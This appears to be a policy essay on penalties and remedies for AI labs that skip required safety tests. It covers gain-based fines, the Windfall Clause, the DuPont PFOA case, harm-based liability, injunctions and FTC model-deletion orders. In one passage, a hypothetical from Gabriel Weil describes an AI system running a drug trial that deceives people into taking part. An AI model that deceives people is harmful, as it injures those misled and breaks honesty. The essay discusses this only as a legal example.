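Bills in Congress are more modest. Senator Maria Cantwell's bill of April 2026, summarised in congress.wiki's *Consumer Protection Remedies Act of 2026* (2026), would let courts order disgorgement going back ten years in the FTC's consumer-protection cases. Another Senate bill, described by the policy tracker PRIA, would let people harmed by AI-made sexual images recover their losses plus any profits, including from a developer that failed to use proper technical controls. Disgorgement of this kind takes only the profit, with no multiple to account for violations that go unpunished.

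State attorneys general are also pursuing technology firms. In August 2026, 51 of them announced a proposed $17 billion settlement with Meta (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Three months later, California sued OpenAI. According to the office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A gain-based penalty would target similar conduct, but the state's announcement emphasises the cost to the public of protecting itself, which is an argument about harm rather than gain.

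### A promise that shrinks every winner's prize

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI developers would promise in advance to donate a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes. This would shrink the prize for winning the race by the same amount whether or not the winner had broken a rule, so nobody would have to detect violations.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams give up safety for a better chance of finishing first. The winner donates a share τ of the prize. How much the labs mind depends on their "donation enmity", written here as d. At d = 0 a donation is as good to a lab as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The promise multiplies the enmity between labs, e, by

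(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Suppose enmity, e, is 0.5, the labs promise half the prize, and d is 0.2. Enmity then falls to about 0.28. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its capability lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For a leader that is 0.2 ahead, the promise therefore raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 40 to 72 percent. If the labs promise the whole prize, the winner ends up no better off than the loser, and neither has a reason to cut safety.

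The labs still have to want to join. In the paper's standard case, with two labs, e = 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give a 23 percent probability of disaster without a promise. Both labs gain by promising everything if d is below about 0.4. In the earlier two-team race with full enmity and a 67 percent probability of disaster, the labs would accept a d as high as 0.83. In general, labs are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because the added safety is worth more to them than the lost profit. Bova and colleagues find that learning who is ahead rarely makes a lab want to abandon the promise, although the leader would like to weaken it.

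These results assume that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, and that the winner then pays. A winner that rich might be able to disrupt any legal attempt to make it pay. The model also assumes that a disaster wipes out the prize for everyone, which gives the labs a selfish reason to invest in safety. They would have less reason to sign if the main danger were to other people.

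A promise to donate profits could still reduce the fine needed. In the earlier two-lab game, donating half the prize would reduce the temptation as much as splitting it 75 to 25, if the labs placed no value on the donation. At a 50 percent detection probability, the necessary fine would fall from 64 to 34. But the clause covers only extreme profits, so it would not apply to a head start worth $200 million.

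### DuPont's choice in 1984

Companies seldom publish how they decide whether to commit a violation, so there is little evidence of how they weigh it in advance. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, reconstructed one such calculation from internal documents that came out in lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont. To make Teflon, DuPont used PFOA, a toxic chemical that does not break down in the environment. In 1984 its managers learned that PFOA had reached the drinking water of nearby communities. They could have stopped using it or installed an incinerator to reduce the emissions, but they carried on as before and doubled production.

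The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales value the savings from not building it at $18.8 million in 1984 terms. DuPont eventually paid or committed more than $1.1 billion, nearly all of it between 2005 and 2017. Discounted at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8 percent, those payments were worth only about $100 million when the managers made their choice. Polluting was therefore profitable, on average, if the chance of being caught and punished was below 19 percent ($18.8 million divided by $100 million).

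Nobody knows what odds the managers had in mind, but Shapira and Zingales find it hard to imagine that they were above 19 percent. DuPont paid as much as it did only after several unlikely events:

- A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the victims' side and fought the case for almost 20 years.
- The victims obtained frank emails that DuPont's staff had not realised a court could search.
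- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a toxic substance claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- The victims' lawyers used settlement money to recruit about 65,000 people for a health study, which led to a much larger settlement.

As an illustration, if the four events were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four was 6.25 percent. Under the break-even rule, F ≥ G/q, the penalty would then have to be 16 times the gain, or about $300 million in 1984 value. DuPont's payments were worth a little over five times the gain, so it would have needed to pay about three times as much on the same dates, roughly $3.4 billion. A single fine in 2017 would have needed to be about $6.6 billion, 350 times the original saving.

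Shapira and Zingales put DuPont's profit from using PFOA at about $1.1 billion in 1984 value. If DuPont had expected to forfeit all of it if caught, with enough interest to preserve its value, the incinerator would have been worth buying at any detection probability above 1.7 percent.

DuPont is only one company, and Shapira and Zingales chose it partly because its good reputation made serious misconduct seem unlikely. Most of the money also settled claims for harm, so the case does not test gain-based fines. It does suggest that a penalty equal to the gain would have achieved very little, since one five times as large may not have been enough. A missing AI evaluation might be discovered in months rather than decades, which would greatly reduce the multiple needed.

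### How large a multiple the law allows

The restitution principle can't justify a fine of 16 times the gain. Under the Restatement, the goal is to remove the profit "while avoiding, so far as possible, the imposition of a penalty". The Ninth Circuit explains that in *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court limited the disgorgement at issue to profits net of legitimate expenses. Taking more than the profit is punishment and needs its own legal basis, such as the federal criminal statute that allows a fine of twice the gain.

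Punishment has to be proportionate. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a fine is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a private lawsuit, it said that few punitive damages awards far above a single-digit multiple of the victim's compensation would be lawful. Neither ruling capped fines at a multiple of the gain, so a fine of 16 times the gain is not automatically unlawful.

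But the two ways of setting a penalty conflict. A proportionate penalty depends on how serious the lab's own conduct was, while the multiple 1/q depends on how many violations go unpunished. At a detection probability of 6.25 percent, a lab caught once would in effect pay for 15 unpunished violations, which other labs may have committed. A court could reasonably find that unfair even if the multiple is calculated correctly.

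Courts may also award less than the law allows. Shapira and Zingales say that judges and jurors usually base punitive damages on factors such as the defendant's wealth rather than on deterrence theory, and often hesitate to impose disproportionate penalties. In the PFOA trials, the victims' only expert witness on the size of the penalty testified about how much money DuPont made per minute. Regulators can be cautious too. Atkinson studied federal clean-air cases in *Profiting from Pollution* and found that whenever a violator still profited after paying the penalty, the regulator could legally have demanded more.

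The 350-fold fine in the DuPont example combines a factor of about 22, which compensates for the 33-year delay, with a factor of 16 for the low chance of being caught. The delay is easier to address because interest can make up for it without punishing anyone. But most courts award simple interest, and most state legislatures cap it. Shapira and Zingales would have courts compound the interest and consider using the company's own borrowing rate.

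### Catching more violations and punishing people

Defenders of gain-based penalties can reply that better monitoring would lower the multiple to a size courts accept. In the DuPont example, a 25 percent chance of being caught would have cut the multiple from 16 to 4.

Rewarding whistleblowers is one way to catch more violations. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who successfully sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it receives at least 15 percent of the money recovered. Many DuPont scientists and lawyers knew about PFOA, and Shapira and Zingales think one of them would have come forward for tens of millions of dollars. A gain-based penalty makes such a reward larger. If the hypothetical lab faced an $800 million penalty, 15 percent would be $120 million, enough to tempt even a very well-paid researcher.

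A larger penalty also gives the company more reason to hide evidence. In 1991, when DuPont's scientists asked for money to study PFOA's effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued", and a company lawyer taught staff what not to write down. An AI rule can partly avoid this by requiring the lab to file its test results, so that a missing record is itself a violation.

Personal penalties would avoid some limits of company fines. A company may be unable to pay 16 times its gain, but the threat of prison or a lost bonus can still affect the executive who approves the release. DuPont's history shows how such penalties can fail. By the time the press began to cover PFOA seriously in 2003, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. The internal documents also contained no sign that the directors or chief executives had taken an active part. Shapira and Zingales warn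 that criminal intent is hard to prove when knowledge is scattered across a large company.

Both problems should be smaller at an AI lab. The executives who approve a release will probably still be there when an investigation begins, and a law could require one of them to certify that the evaluation took place. Company law applies similar but weaker pressure. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, requires directors to set up a system to monitor compliance and to respond to its warnings, and shareholders can sue them if they don't. In recent years Delaware's courts have become more willing to hear these cases and to count missing documents against directors, but in 2025 the state's legislature restricted shareholders' access to the company records they need to sue.

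## The case for penalties that follow the harm

A penalty based on the gain works only if the court measures the gain correctly. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, argue that basing the penalty on the harm is generally safer, because a court can misjudge the harm badly and still deter the violation.

### A small error in the gain

Suppose an act earns a company 100 and costs other people 1,000. A court that knew both figures could deter the act by charging either one. But if the court estimates the gain at 95 and charges that, the company keeps 5 and goes ahead, and society is 900 worse off. The company would still keep 5 if the harm were 100,000.

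A court that bases the penalty on the harm has much more room for error. If it underestimates the harm by 30 percent, the penalty is 700, still seven times the gain. The act becomes profitable only if the court underestimates the harm by more than 90 percent.

Polinsky and Shavell also calculated the effect of court errors on a million people whose possible gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100. When courts misjudged both figures by up to $1, total welfare fell by 32 percent under gain-based penalties and by less than 1 percent under harm-based ones. With errors of up to $25 in the harm, it fell by 35 percent under gain-based penalties and 4 percent under harm-based ones.

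These results assume that people know in advance how the court will err. If a company knows only that courts are right on average, and it pays every time it breaks the rule, it expects to pay its full gain and has no reason to break it. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same result for strict liability, which applies even to someone who took reasonable care. They count this against gain-based penalties, because the penalties then also deter acts that do more good than harm.

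An AI lab may well be able to predict that a court will underestimate its gain. If the court missed the $120 million the hypothetical lab earned from customers who signed up early and stayed, it would take only $80 million of the $200 million gain.

Adding a safety margin to the estimated gain would help. Polinsky and Shavell accept that charging the gain plus an extra amount might work better than charging the harm, because smaller penalties can cost less to impose. The margin has to come on top of the multiple for undetected violations. If a company gains 100, the regulator estimates 95, and the detection probability is 50 percent, doubling the estimate gives an expected payment of 95, and the company still keeps 5 on average.

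### When the harm is the harder figure

Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker when courts know much less about the harm than about the gain. Suppose the lab's untested model really has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $50 billion accident, so the expected harm is $500 million. A regulator that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 would charge only $50 million. The lab would then skip the test to gain $200 million, even if detection were certain, and society would bear an expected net loss of $300 million. If the regulator instead based the penalty on the gain, it could underestimate that gain by a quarter, at $150 million, and still deter the lab by adding a 50 percent margin, for a penalty of $225 million.

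Harm-based penalties can also deter better when a court can act only after harm occurs. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an act that earns $100 and has a 50 percent chance of causing $500 of harm. Taking the gain would cost the offender $50 on average, while charging for the harm would cost $250, so only the harm-based penalty outweighs the $100 gain and deters the act. This advantage disappears when a regulator enforces a testing rule, because it can punish a skipped test whether or not an accident follows.

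### Harm for efficiency, gain for full deterrence

Since 1978, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has based its civil penalties for air and water pollution on the violator's gain, plus a sum for the seriousness of the violation. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *An Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage Economic Benefit Advisory Panel* (2005) questioned whether penalties should start from the violator's gain. The panel, mostly academic economists, was asked mainly about a narrower issue, profits from extra sales and head starts.

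The panel recommended setting the penalty at the harm divided by the probability of punishment whenever the goal is economic efficiency. A company's expected penalty then equals the harm it does, so it breaks the rule only if it gains more than that. In the panel's example, a firm saves $100 by not installing a safety valve, and 10,000 gallons of crude oil spill onto a sensitive coast, so the $100 is clearly the wrong starting point for the penalty.

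Where the goal is to deter every violation, the panel recommended dividing the gain by the probability of punishment instead, which is the break-even rule. Its example was violent assault, which society would never accept, however much the offender gained. The panel thought pollution was usually different because it comes from useful activity, but acknowledged that many environmental laws seem to aim at stopping every violation. For those laws, it supported keeping the gain as the basis for penalties.

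For breaches of safety rules, the panel would charge the expected harm, since nobody can know beforehand how bad a particular spill will be. The two approaches give very different penalties for the hypothetical lab, with its $200 million gain and 25 percent detection probability:

| Chance of a $50 billion accident | Expected harm | Harm-based penalty | Gain-based penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | $20 million | $800 million |
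| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | $200 million | $800 million |
| 1 in 250 | $200 million | $800 million | $800 million |
| 1 in 100 | $500 million | $2 billion | $800 million |

Both approaches need an estimate of the detection probability, and the panel thought a rough figure for each type of violation would be enough. It cited research implying a probability of about 25 percent for four kinds of consumer fraud and 60 percent for large oil spills. One way to estimate the probability is to compare the violations found by two independent sources. If evaluators discovered 10 skipped tests, whistleblowers reported 8, and 4 were on both lists, the evaluators caught half of the whistleblowers' cases. If they also caught half of all cases, there were 20 in total, and the two sources together found 14, or 70 percent.

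### What a testing rule is for

Under the efficiency goal, a lab should skip a test whenever it gains more than the public stands to lose. This treats the lab's gain as a gain to society, but in a race most of that gain is a rival's loss. In the earlier two-lab game, a lab that cut corners alone gained 32 and its rival lost 30, so their combined gain was only the 2 saved on testing.

Suppose cutting corners also exposed the public to an expected harm of 10. A penalty of 10 would leave the lab 22 ahead, although society would lose 8, ignoring any benefit to customers from an earlier release. If the regulator also counted the rival's loss as harm, the penalty would rise to 40 and deter the lab. But the regulator would then have to work out what the lead was worth, which is also the hardest part of calculating the gain.

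A lab that skips a required test also deprives regulators of evidence about the harm. Regulators require tests partly because they don't know whether a model's chance of causing a disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Full deterrence is therefore the better goal for a testing rule. If some releases are too minor to need a test, the legislature can exempt them rather than let each lab decide when to skip the test and pay the penalty.

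### When the harm is more than a lab can pay

Once a model has injured people, the harm is the natural basis for what the lab owes. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a bill for strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove carelessness. The institute argues that victims can't prove it when the evidence is inside the labs.

However, a company can't lose more than it has. Friedman notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that an AI system might help someone spread a worse virus. A lab couldn't pay damages on that scale, so its victims would bear most of the loss, and the lab would have little financial reason to make a huge disaster smaller.

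Limited assets can weaken a developer's incentive to spend on ordinary safety measures. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. A $10 million safety programme would cut the probability of that damage from 2 percent to 1 percent, and a $50 million programme would cut it to 0.5 percent. The larger programme costs $40 million more and reduces the expected damage by a further $1 billion. But the developer can lose only $5 billion, so its own expected loss falls by just $25 million more, and under strict liability it would choose the cheaper programme.

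Ramakrishnan prefers negligence liability, which applies only if the developer failed to take reasonable care. A better safety programme might then save the company by helping it persuade a jury that it had been careful. Even so, a developer that has caused a disaster might race harder while awaiting the verdict, because only a breakthrough could earn it enough to survive.

Labs become judgment-proof at different levels of damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but many start-ups probably could not. OpenAI's ability to pay was doubtful in mid-2025, because it would probably have had to raise the money from investors, who might have pulled out instead.

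Trout concluded that other pressures, including the race for market share, may distort safety decisions at least as much as limited funds do. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. If Trout is right, ensuring that labs can pay for a disaster would still leave much of the temptation to cut corners.

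### Charging for disasters that almost happened

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to charge AI companies for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe occurs. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. Under his proposal, the company would pay for their injuries, plus punitive damages for the risk that its system would do something far worse.

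Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out a formula for each plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.
- C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is all the harm the developer could expect to cause that courts can compensate.
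- E_P measures how far precautions against this kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury halves the risk, E_P is 1, and if it reduces the risk by only 10 percent, E_P is 0.2.
- E_A is the average of that measure across all compensable harms.

Suppose a release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe, which makes N $10 billion, and suppose C_T is $100 million. A patient who lost $1 million would receive $100 million in punitive damages if E_P equalled E_A, or $50 million if E_P were half of E_A. Weil includes E_P and E_A because labs might otherwise prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this danger.

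The proposal depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. According to Weil, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only 10 times that loss if there were 10. With Trout's $20 billion limit on insurable losses, those ceilings are $20 trillion and $200 billion, and only the higher one would cover a disaster as costly as COVID-19.

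An award of 100 times the victim's loss would also far exceed the single-digit multiples that the Supreme Court generally allows for punitive damages. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises this constitutional problem and adds that suitable near misses may be hard to find and that such awards may be too unpredictable to make labs more careful. Trout proposes that the government insure the largest risks and charge premiums that reflect the danger.

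Weil suggests estimating N with model evaluations that test whether a system could cause a catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. If the lab had skipped those evaluations, the court could still ask what the lab should have known, but it would have much less evidence.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes to address the judgment-proof problem through shared residual liability, under which the other frontier labs pay whatever the responsible lab cannot. Each lab's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its computing power and its revenue from AI. If a lab caused $100 billion in damage and could pay only $30 billion, three rivals with risk shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent would owe $35 billion, $21 billion and $14 billion of the remaining $70 billion.

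AI labs could share the cost of each other's disasters under a system modeled on state insurance guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the claims of a member that fails. Friedman expects this to make labs watch each other more closely. They might agree on outside audits or share safety tools, perhaps with an exemption from antitrust law.

A lab might also take more risks if its rivals will pay for some of the damage. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make the responsible lab spend everything it has before the others contribute. The lab's maximum loss is then the same as before, so any extra caution has to come from pressure by its rivals. They may not be able to see whether it ran its tests. Friedman also points out that the arrangement would achieve little if courts rarely found labs liable.

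### Acting before anyone is hurt

Supporters of gain-based penalties can reply that a regulator can punish a skipped test before anyone is hurt, while the lab still has its money. The hypothetical lab could pay an $800 million penalty out of its $3.2 billion profit on the model, but it could not pay for a $50 billion accident.

Early enforcement would also counter a side effect of liability for harm. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage labs from investigating risks, because test results may help victims prove what caused an injury and that the lab knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for labs that cause harm without having hired independent evaluators, but doubts this would be enough and wants the law to require labs to investigate risks in advance. A gain-based penalty could enforce that requirement.

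A profit-based penalty would not reach a lab that completes every required test and then carelessly releases a dangerous model. That lab has broken no testing rule and has no unlawful gain to give up, so liability for harm is still needed in that case. For a skipped test, a legislature could base the penalty on the larger of the gain and the harm, as the US Sentencing Commission does in its default fines for organisations. In the hypothetical case, the penalty would be based on the gain unless the chance of a $50 billion accident was above 1 in 250.

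## The case for stopping the release instead of fining it

If a court fines a lab five years after it skipped a safety test, the lab may still have its lead. The fine normally goes to the state, so a rival that ran its tests doesn't recover the time or customers it lost. If the model is dangerous, people have already been using it for five years. Critics of fines would therefore rather prevent the release, reverse it, or take away the time the lab gained.

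Even a fine large enough to deter other companies can leave a harmful model in use. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *The Deletion Remedy* that a company will probably keep using a model that still makes money, unless each further use brings another fine.

### Approval before sale

Drug approval is the best-known example of stopping a release in advance. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, based largely on clinical trials the company must run. A company that skips the trials can't lawfully sell the drug, so it gets no head start and no court has to work out what one was worth. The violation is also easy to see, because selling the drug without approval is itself illegal.

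A company that can't skip a trial can still falsify one. In the earlier two-lab game, suppose a regulator must approve each model and bars any lab it catches faking its evaluation. If the other lab complied, it then wins the whole prize. A lab with a compliant rival has no reason to fake once the detection probability, q, reaches 0.40, the same threshold as under forfeiture. If its rival is faking too, complying is worthwhile when

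20 + 80q ≥ 50(1 − q²) + 2

which requires a q of only about 0.33. Both labs therefore comply if the regulator catches at least 40 percent of faked evaluations, compared with 64 percent when the winner forfeits its prize to the state. A court would struggle to move customers from a cheating lab to an honest one, but a lab that never gets approval has no customers to move.

But drug approval is slow. Trials take years, and the agency then aims to decide most standard applications for wholly new drugs within ten months of accepting them. Since 1984, US law has let companies recover up to five years of the patent life they lose to testing and review. An AI lab has no similar protection, so it could lose the lead while waiting for approval unless its rivals had to wait too.

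Regulators also know what a drug is supposed to do and which patients will take it, but evaluators have no agreed pass mark for a general-purpose AI model. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators can do little more than basic checks in three weeks. Approval after such a short test might give the public false confidence. A ban on sales would leave the lab free to use the model internally, which is why annawang's proposed waiting period covers internal use.

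### Taking back the time gained

Without an approval system, a court can still order a company to stop selling its product for as long as the violation sped up the release. Trade-secret law already works this way. A company that steals a rival's design might eventually have developed the same design itself, so the theft mainly saves it time.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trade Secrets Act with 1985 Amendments* (1985), a model law that most US states have adopted, lets a judge extend an injunction even after a secret becomes public. Section 2(a) allows the extension for "an additional reasonable period of time" to remove the commercial advantage that the theft would otherwise bring.

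English courts call similar orders "springboard" injunctions and often use them against former employees who take confidential information, such as client lists, to a competing business. In *QBE v Dymoke* (2012), the High Court confirmed that these orders can also cover advantages gained through other serious breaches of an employee's duties. But a court will grant one only while the wrongdoer still has the unfair advantage, so a regulator that takes years to prove an AI lab skipped a test could be too late.

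The Ninth Circuit's *Lamb-Weston, Inc. v. McCain Foods, Ltd* (1991) is an example of how a court decides the length of a ban. The food company Lamb-Weston began developing a way to make spiral french fries in 1986, and its competitor McCain began its own effort in 1989. McCain hired the contractor who was making Lamb-Weston's special blades, and a Lamb-Weston employee allegedly gave McCain a confidential patent application. By December 1990, McCain was producing spiral fries.

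Lamb-Weston sued the next month. In March 1991, before any trial, a magistrate judge banned McCain for eight months from making or selling products that used the technology. The judge indicated that the length of the ban matched McCain's head start but did not explain the calculation.

McCain appealed, arguing that it had gained at most a year from April 19, 1990, so the ban should end after about three weeks. The Ninth Circuit applied the rule that a ban should last as long as the defendant would have needed to develop the product legitimately. Lamb-Weston had presented testimony that its own work on the blade's materials, dimensions and manufacture took about a year and a half. The court upheld the eight-month ban, which would end 19 months after April 19, 1990, but encouraged trial judges to make more specific findings. It also upheld the ban's worldwide scope, because sales anywhere would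 let McCain profit from its head start and shut Lamb-Weston out of new markets.

An earlier case over tape recorders led to a longer ban. According to LexPlug's *Winston Research Corp. v. Minnesota Min. & Mfg. Co*, the company that owned the secret had spent four years developing its machine. Carroll, in *Winston Research Corp. v. 3M Corp*, says a firm founded by a former employee built an equivalent in just over a year, and the trial court banned its sale for two years. A court has to estimate how long an honest competitor would have needed, and neither company's development time directly measures that.

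The gain from skipping a safety test should be easier to measure in time than in money. If the law requires 20 business days of testing, a lab that skips it gains four weeks. A regulator can cancel that gain by ordering the lab to withdraw the model until it has completed the test. If the regulator acts two weeks after the release, the model returns to the market in week six, two weeks later than if the lab had obeyed, so the lab loses as many weeks of sales as it gained. If the regulator acts after ten weeks, the lab has gained four weeks of sales and loses four.

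But a week on the market is worth more at some times than at others. Four weeks off the market a year later might cost the hypothetical lab much less than the $120 million it gained from customers who signed up early and stayed. It might also cost the lab more, if business customers that depend on the model leave for good.

Judges rarely calculate head starts as carefully as trade-secret law suggests they should. Oswald (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Permanent Injunction Life in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases*, studied permanent injunctions in cases that federal trial courts decided between 2009 and 2022. Most had no stated time limit. Just over a fifth had one, averaging less than two and a half years, and head-start reasoning played little part in the outcomes. The parties seldom asked for more precision, and Oswald suggests that simple orders may save everyone time. An open-ended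 ban could be much too harsh for an AI model that competitors might overtake within months, so a testing law should specify how long the ban lasts.

### Deleting the model

Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered some companies to destroy models as well as data. Its first case was against Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data to target political advertising. The FTC said the company had falsely claimed not to collect information that could identify users, and ordered it to destroy the data and any algorithms that came from it "in whole or in part". Supporters call this remedy "algorithmic disgorgement" because it stops a company from profiting from data it obtained illegally. Wilf-Townsend prefers "model deletion" because disgorgement takes only the profit that came from the wrongdoing, while these orders destroy the whole model.

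The FTC used similar wording in later cases:

| Company | Year of order | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Deceived Facebook users about the data it collected |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Misled users of its photo app about face recognition and the deletion of their photos |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Collected children's data without proper parental consent |
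| Edmodo | 2023 | Collected pupils' data without proper parental consent |
| Ring | 2023 | Gave staff and contractors access to customers' private videos |
| Rite Aid | 2024 | Used face recognition unfairly to look for suspected shoplifters |
| Avast | 2024 | Sold browsing data after claiming its products would block tracking |

The US Federal Trade Commission also ordered deletion in its cases against X-Mode and Cerebral in 2024 and against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics in January 2025. That same month, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model built with data from about 40 million KakaoPay users.

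No court has ruled on whether the FTC can order deletion if a company objects. Cambridge Analytica had already shut down and did not contest its order, and the other companies settled. In 2021, the Supreme Court held that one of the FTC's main powers did not let it recover past profits. Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion should survive that ruling because it takes no money and restricts only future conduct. In a 2025 review for Jotwell, Margot Kaminski suggests that FTC commissioners may have been building a replacement for the powers they were losing. That might explain why they ordered deletion more often after 2021, but not the first order, which dates from 2019.

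The FTC may now be losing interest in deletion orders. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, reported that Commissioner Mark Meador had said such orders were "viewed as the more extreme measures".

Deletion appeals to regulators partly because they don't have to calculate the gain. It can also be a large penalty. If a court destroyed the hypothetical lab's model on the day of release, the lab would lose its whole $3.2 billion profit. The break-even rule requires a loss of only $800 million at a 25 percent detection probability, so deletion would be enough as long as at least a quarter of the model's profit was still to come. A later order would be too weak, and one at the end of the model's commercial life would cost the lab almost nothing.

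### Why deletion often misses its target

Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, argues that regulators are using deletion for two different purposes. They may want to take away a model because a company built it with illegal data, or remove it from use because it harms people, much like a product recall. Lee makes four criticisms:

- **It may not address the wrong.** Rite Aid staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false face-recognition match. The FTC ordered the company to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. Lee argues that the main problem was how Rite Aid used the system and treated its customers, which deleting those models would not fix.
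- **It may cost the wrongdoer very little.** Rite Aid bought its system from other companies and was not in the business of building models, so it had little to lose.
- **It assumes that the model would not have existed without the violation.** A company that used a little illegal data might have built almost the same model without it. Deletion makes more sense if that data provides most of the model's value.
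- **It can hurt people who did nothing wrong.** If a hiring tool discriminates against women, destroying the language model behind it would also disable a harmless email tool that uses the same model.

A recent case fits Lee's second and fourth criticisms. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid breached its privacy policy by giving about three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), Clarifai deleted the photos and the models trained on them after OkCupid settled with the FTC, although nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. OkCupid paid no financial penalty. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reported that the proposed settlement prohibited OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group from misrepresenting how they handle personal data.

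Wilf-Townsend gives a more extreme example of disproportion. Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009 percent of the text reportedly used to train GPT-4. If using them had been illegal, the FTC's wording would require OpenAI to delete the whole model. The same would be true for a single 500-word blog post. Private litigants with small claims could use the threat of deletion to demand large settlements.

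To avoid such results, Wilf-Townsend wants judges to consider how much of the model's value came from the illegal data, how blameworthy the company was, who would suffer from deletion, and whether a milder order would work. Kaminski objects that answering the first question requires the difficult valuation that deletion was supposed to avoid.

Lee's second criticism matters less when a lab skips a safety test, because the lab that broke the rule usually owns the model. The third matters much more, because the lab would probably have released the same model four weeks later if it had obeyed, so deletion would destroy something it was entitled to sell. Lee suggests narrower remedies, such as banning particular uses or retraining a model to change its behaviour. For a skipped test, the closest equivalent is to withdraw the model until the lab completes it. Deletion would be justified if the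 test then revealed a serious danger that the lab could not fix.

### Mistaken orders and lasting advantages

Because lost time is hard to restore, a mistaken stop is also harder to correct than a mistaken fine, which a court can refund with interest. If a regulator wrongly delayed the hypothetical lab by four weeks, the lab could lose $190 million in early sales and lasting customers, or $2 billion if those weeks decided who led the market. The public may lose less than the lab, because customers can use a rival's model in the meantime.

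In US federal courts, a company that wins a preliminary injunction generally has to post security, which compensates the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Federal agencies are exempt, so a lab that an agency stopped by mistake would have no security to claim against. Wrongly ordering a lab to delete its model would be worse, because the lab would have to pay to train it again. A court could reduce that risk by having the lab keep the model in secure storage, unused, until any appeal is over.

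Some of the lab's gains would survive even a justified order. Its engineers would remember what worked, and it would keep any money that investors put in after the early launch. Customers who joined for the new model might stay and use an older one. Wilf-Townsend points out that existing models can also help train new ones, so an order against one model may leave part of its value in its successors. If the lab has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, other people can keep their copies whatever a court orders.

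### Combining a stop with a penalty

A temporary stop has the same weakness as plain disgorgement. Even if it removes the whole gain, G, it does so only when the authorities catch the lab, so the lab still expects to keep (1 − q)G. Lengthening the stop would help, but US courts generally try to make injunctions no more burdensome than necessary to fix the harm. A fine, F, can make up the difference:

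F ≥ G(1 − q)/q

The stop reduces the necessary fine by exactly the gain it removes. For a gain of $200 million, the figures are:

| Detection probability | Fine without a stop | Fine with a stop that removes the whole gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $800 million | $600 million |
| 50% | $400 million | $200 million |
| 90% | $222 million | $22 million |

A stop can therefore provide most of the deterrence if the authorities catch nearly every violation, but the lab still needs to face a large fine if they catch only a few. For example, a stop could recover the $70 million from early sales and make the lab spend the $10 million it had saved on testing, but leave it with its new customers. At a detection probability of 25 percent, that stop would reduce the necessary fine only to $720 million.

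A stop can also take effect sooner than a fine. Lamb-Weston obtained its ban within three months of suing. A regulator could withdraw an untested model quickly and calculate the gain later, when it had better sales records. A stop also works against a young lab that is racing for a lead worth $2 billion but can't pay an $8 billion penalty. The lab still needs a reason to obey the order, however. Merger law, for example, combines compulsory waiting periods with fines for companies that close a deal early, and the EU AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a model as well as fine its developer.

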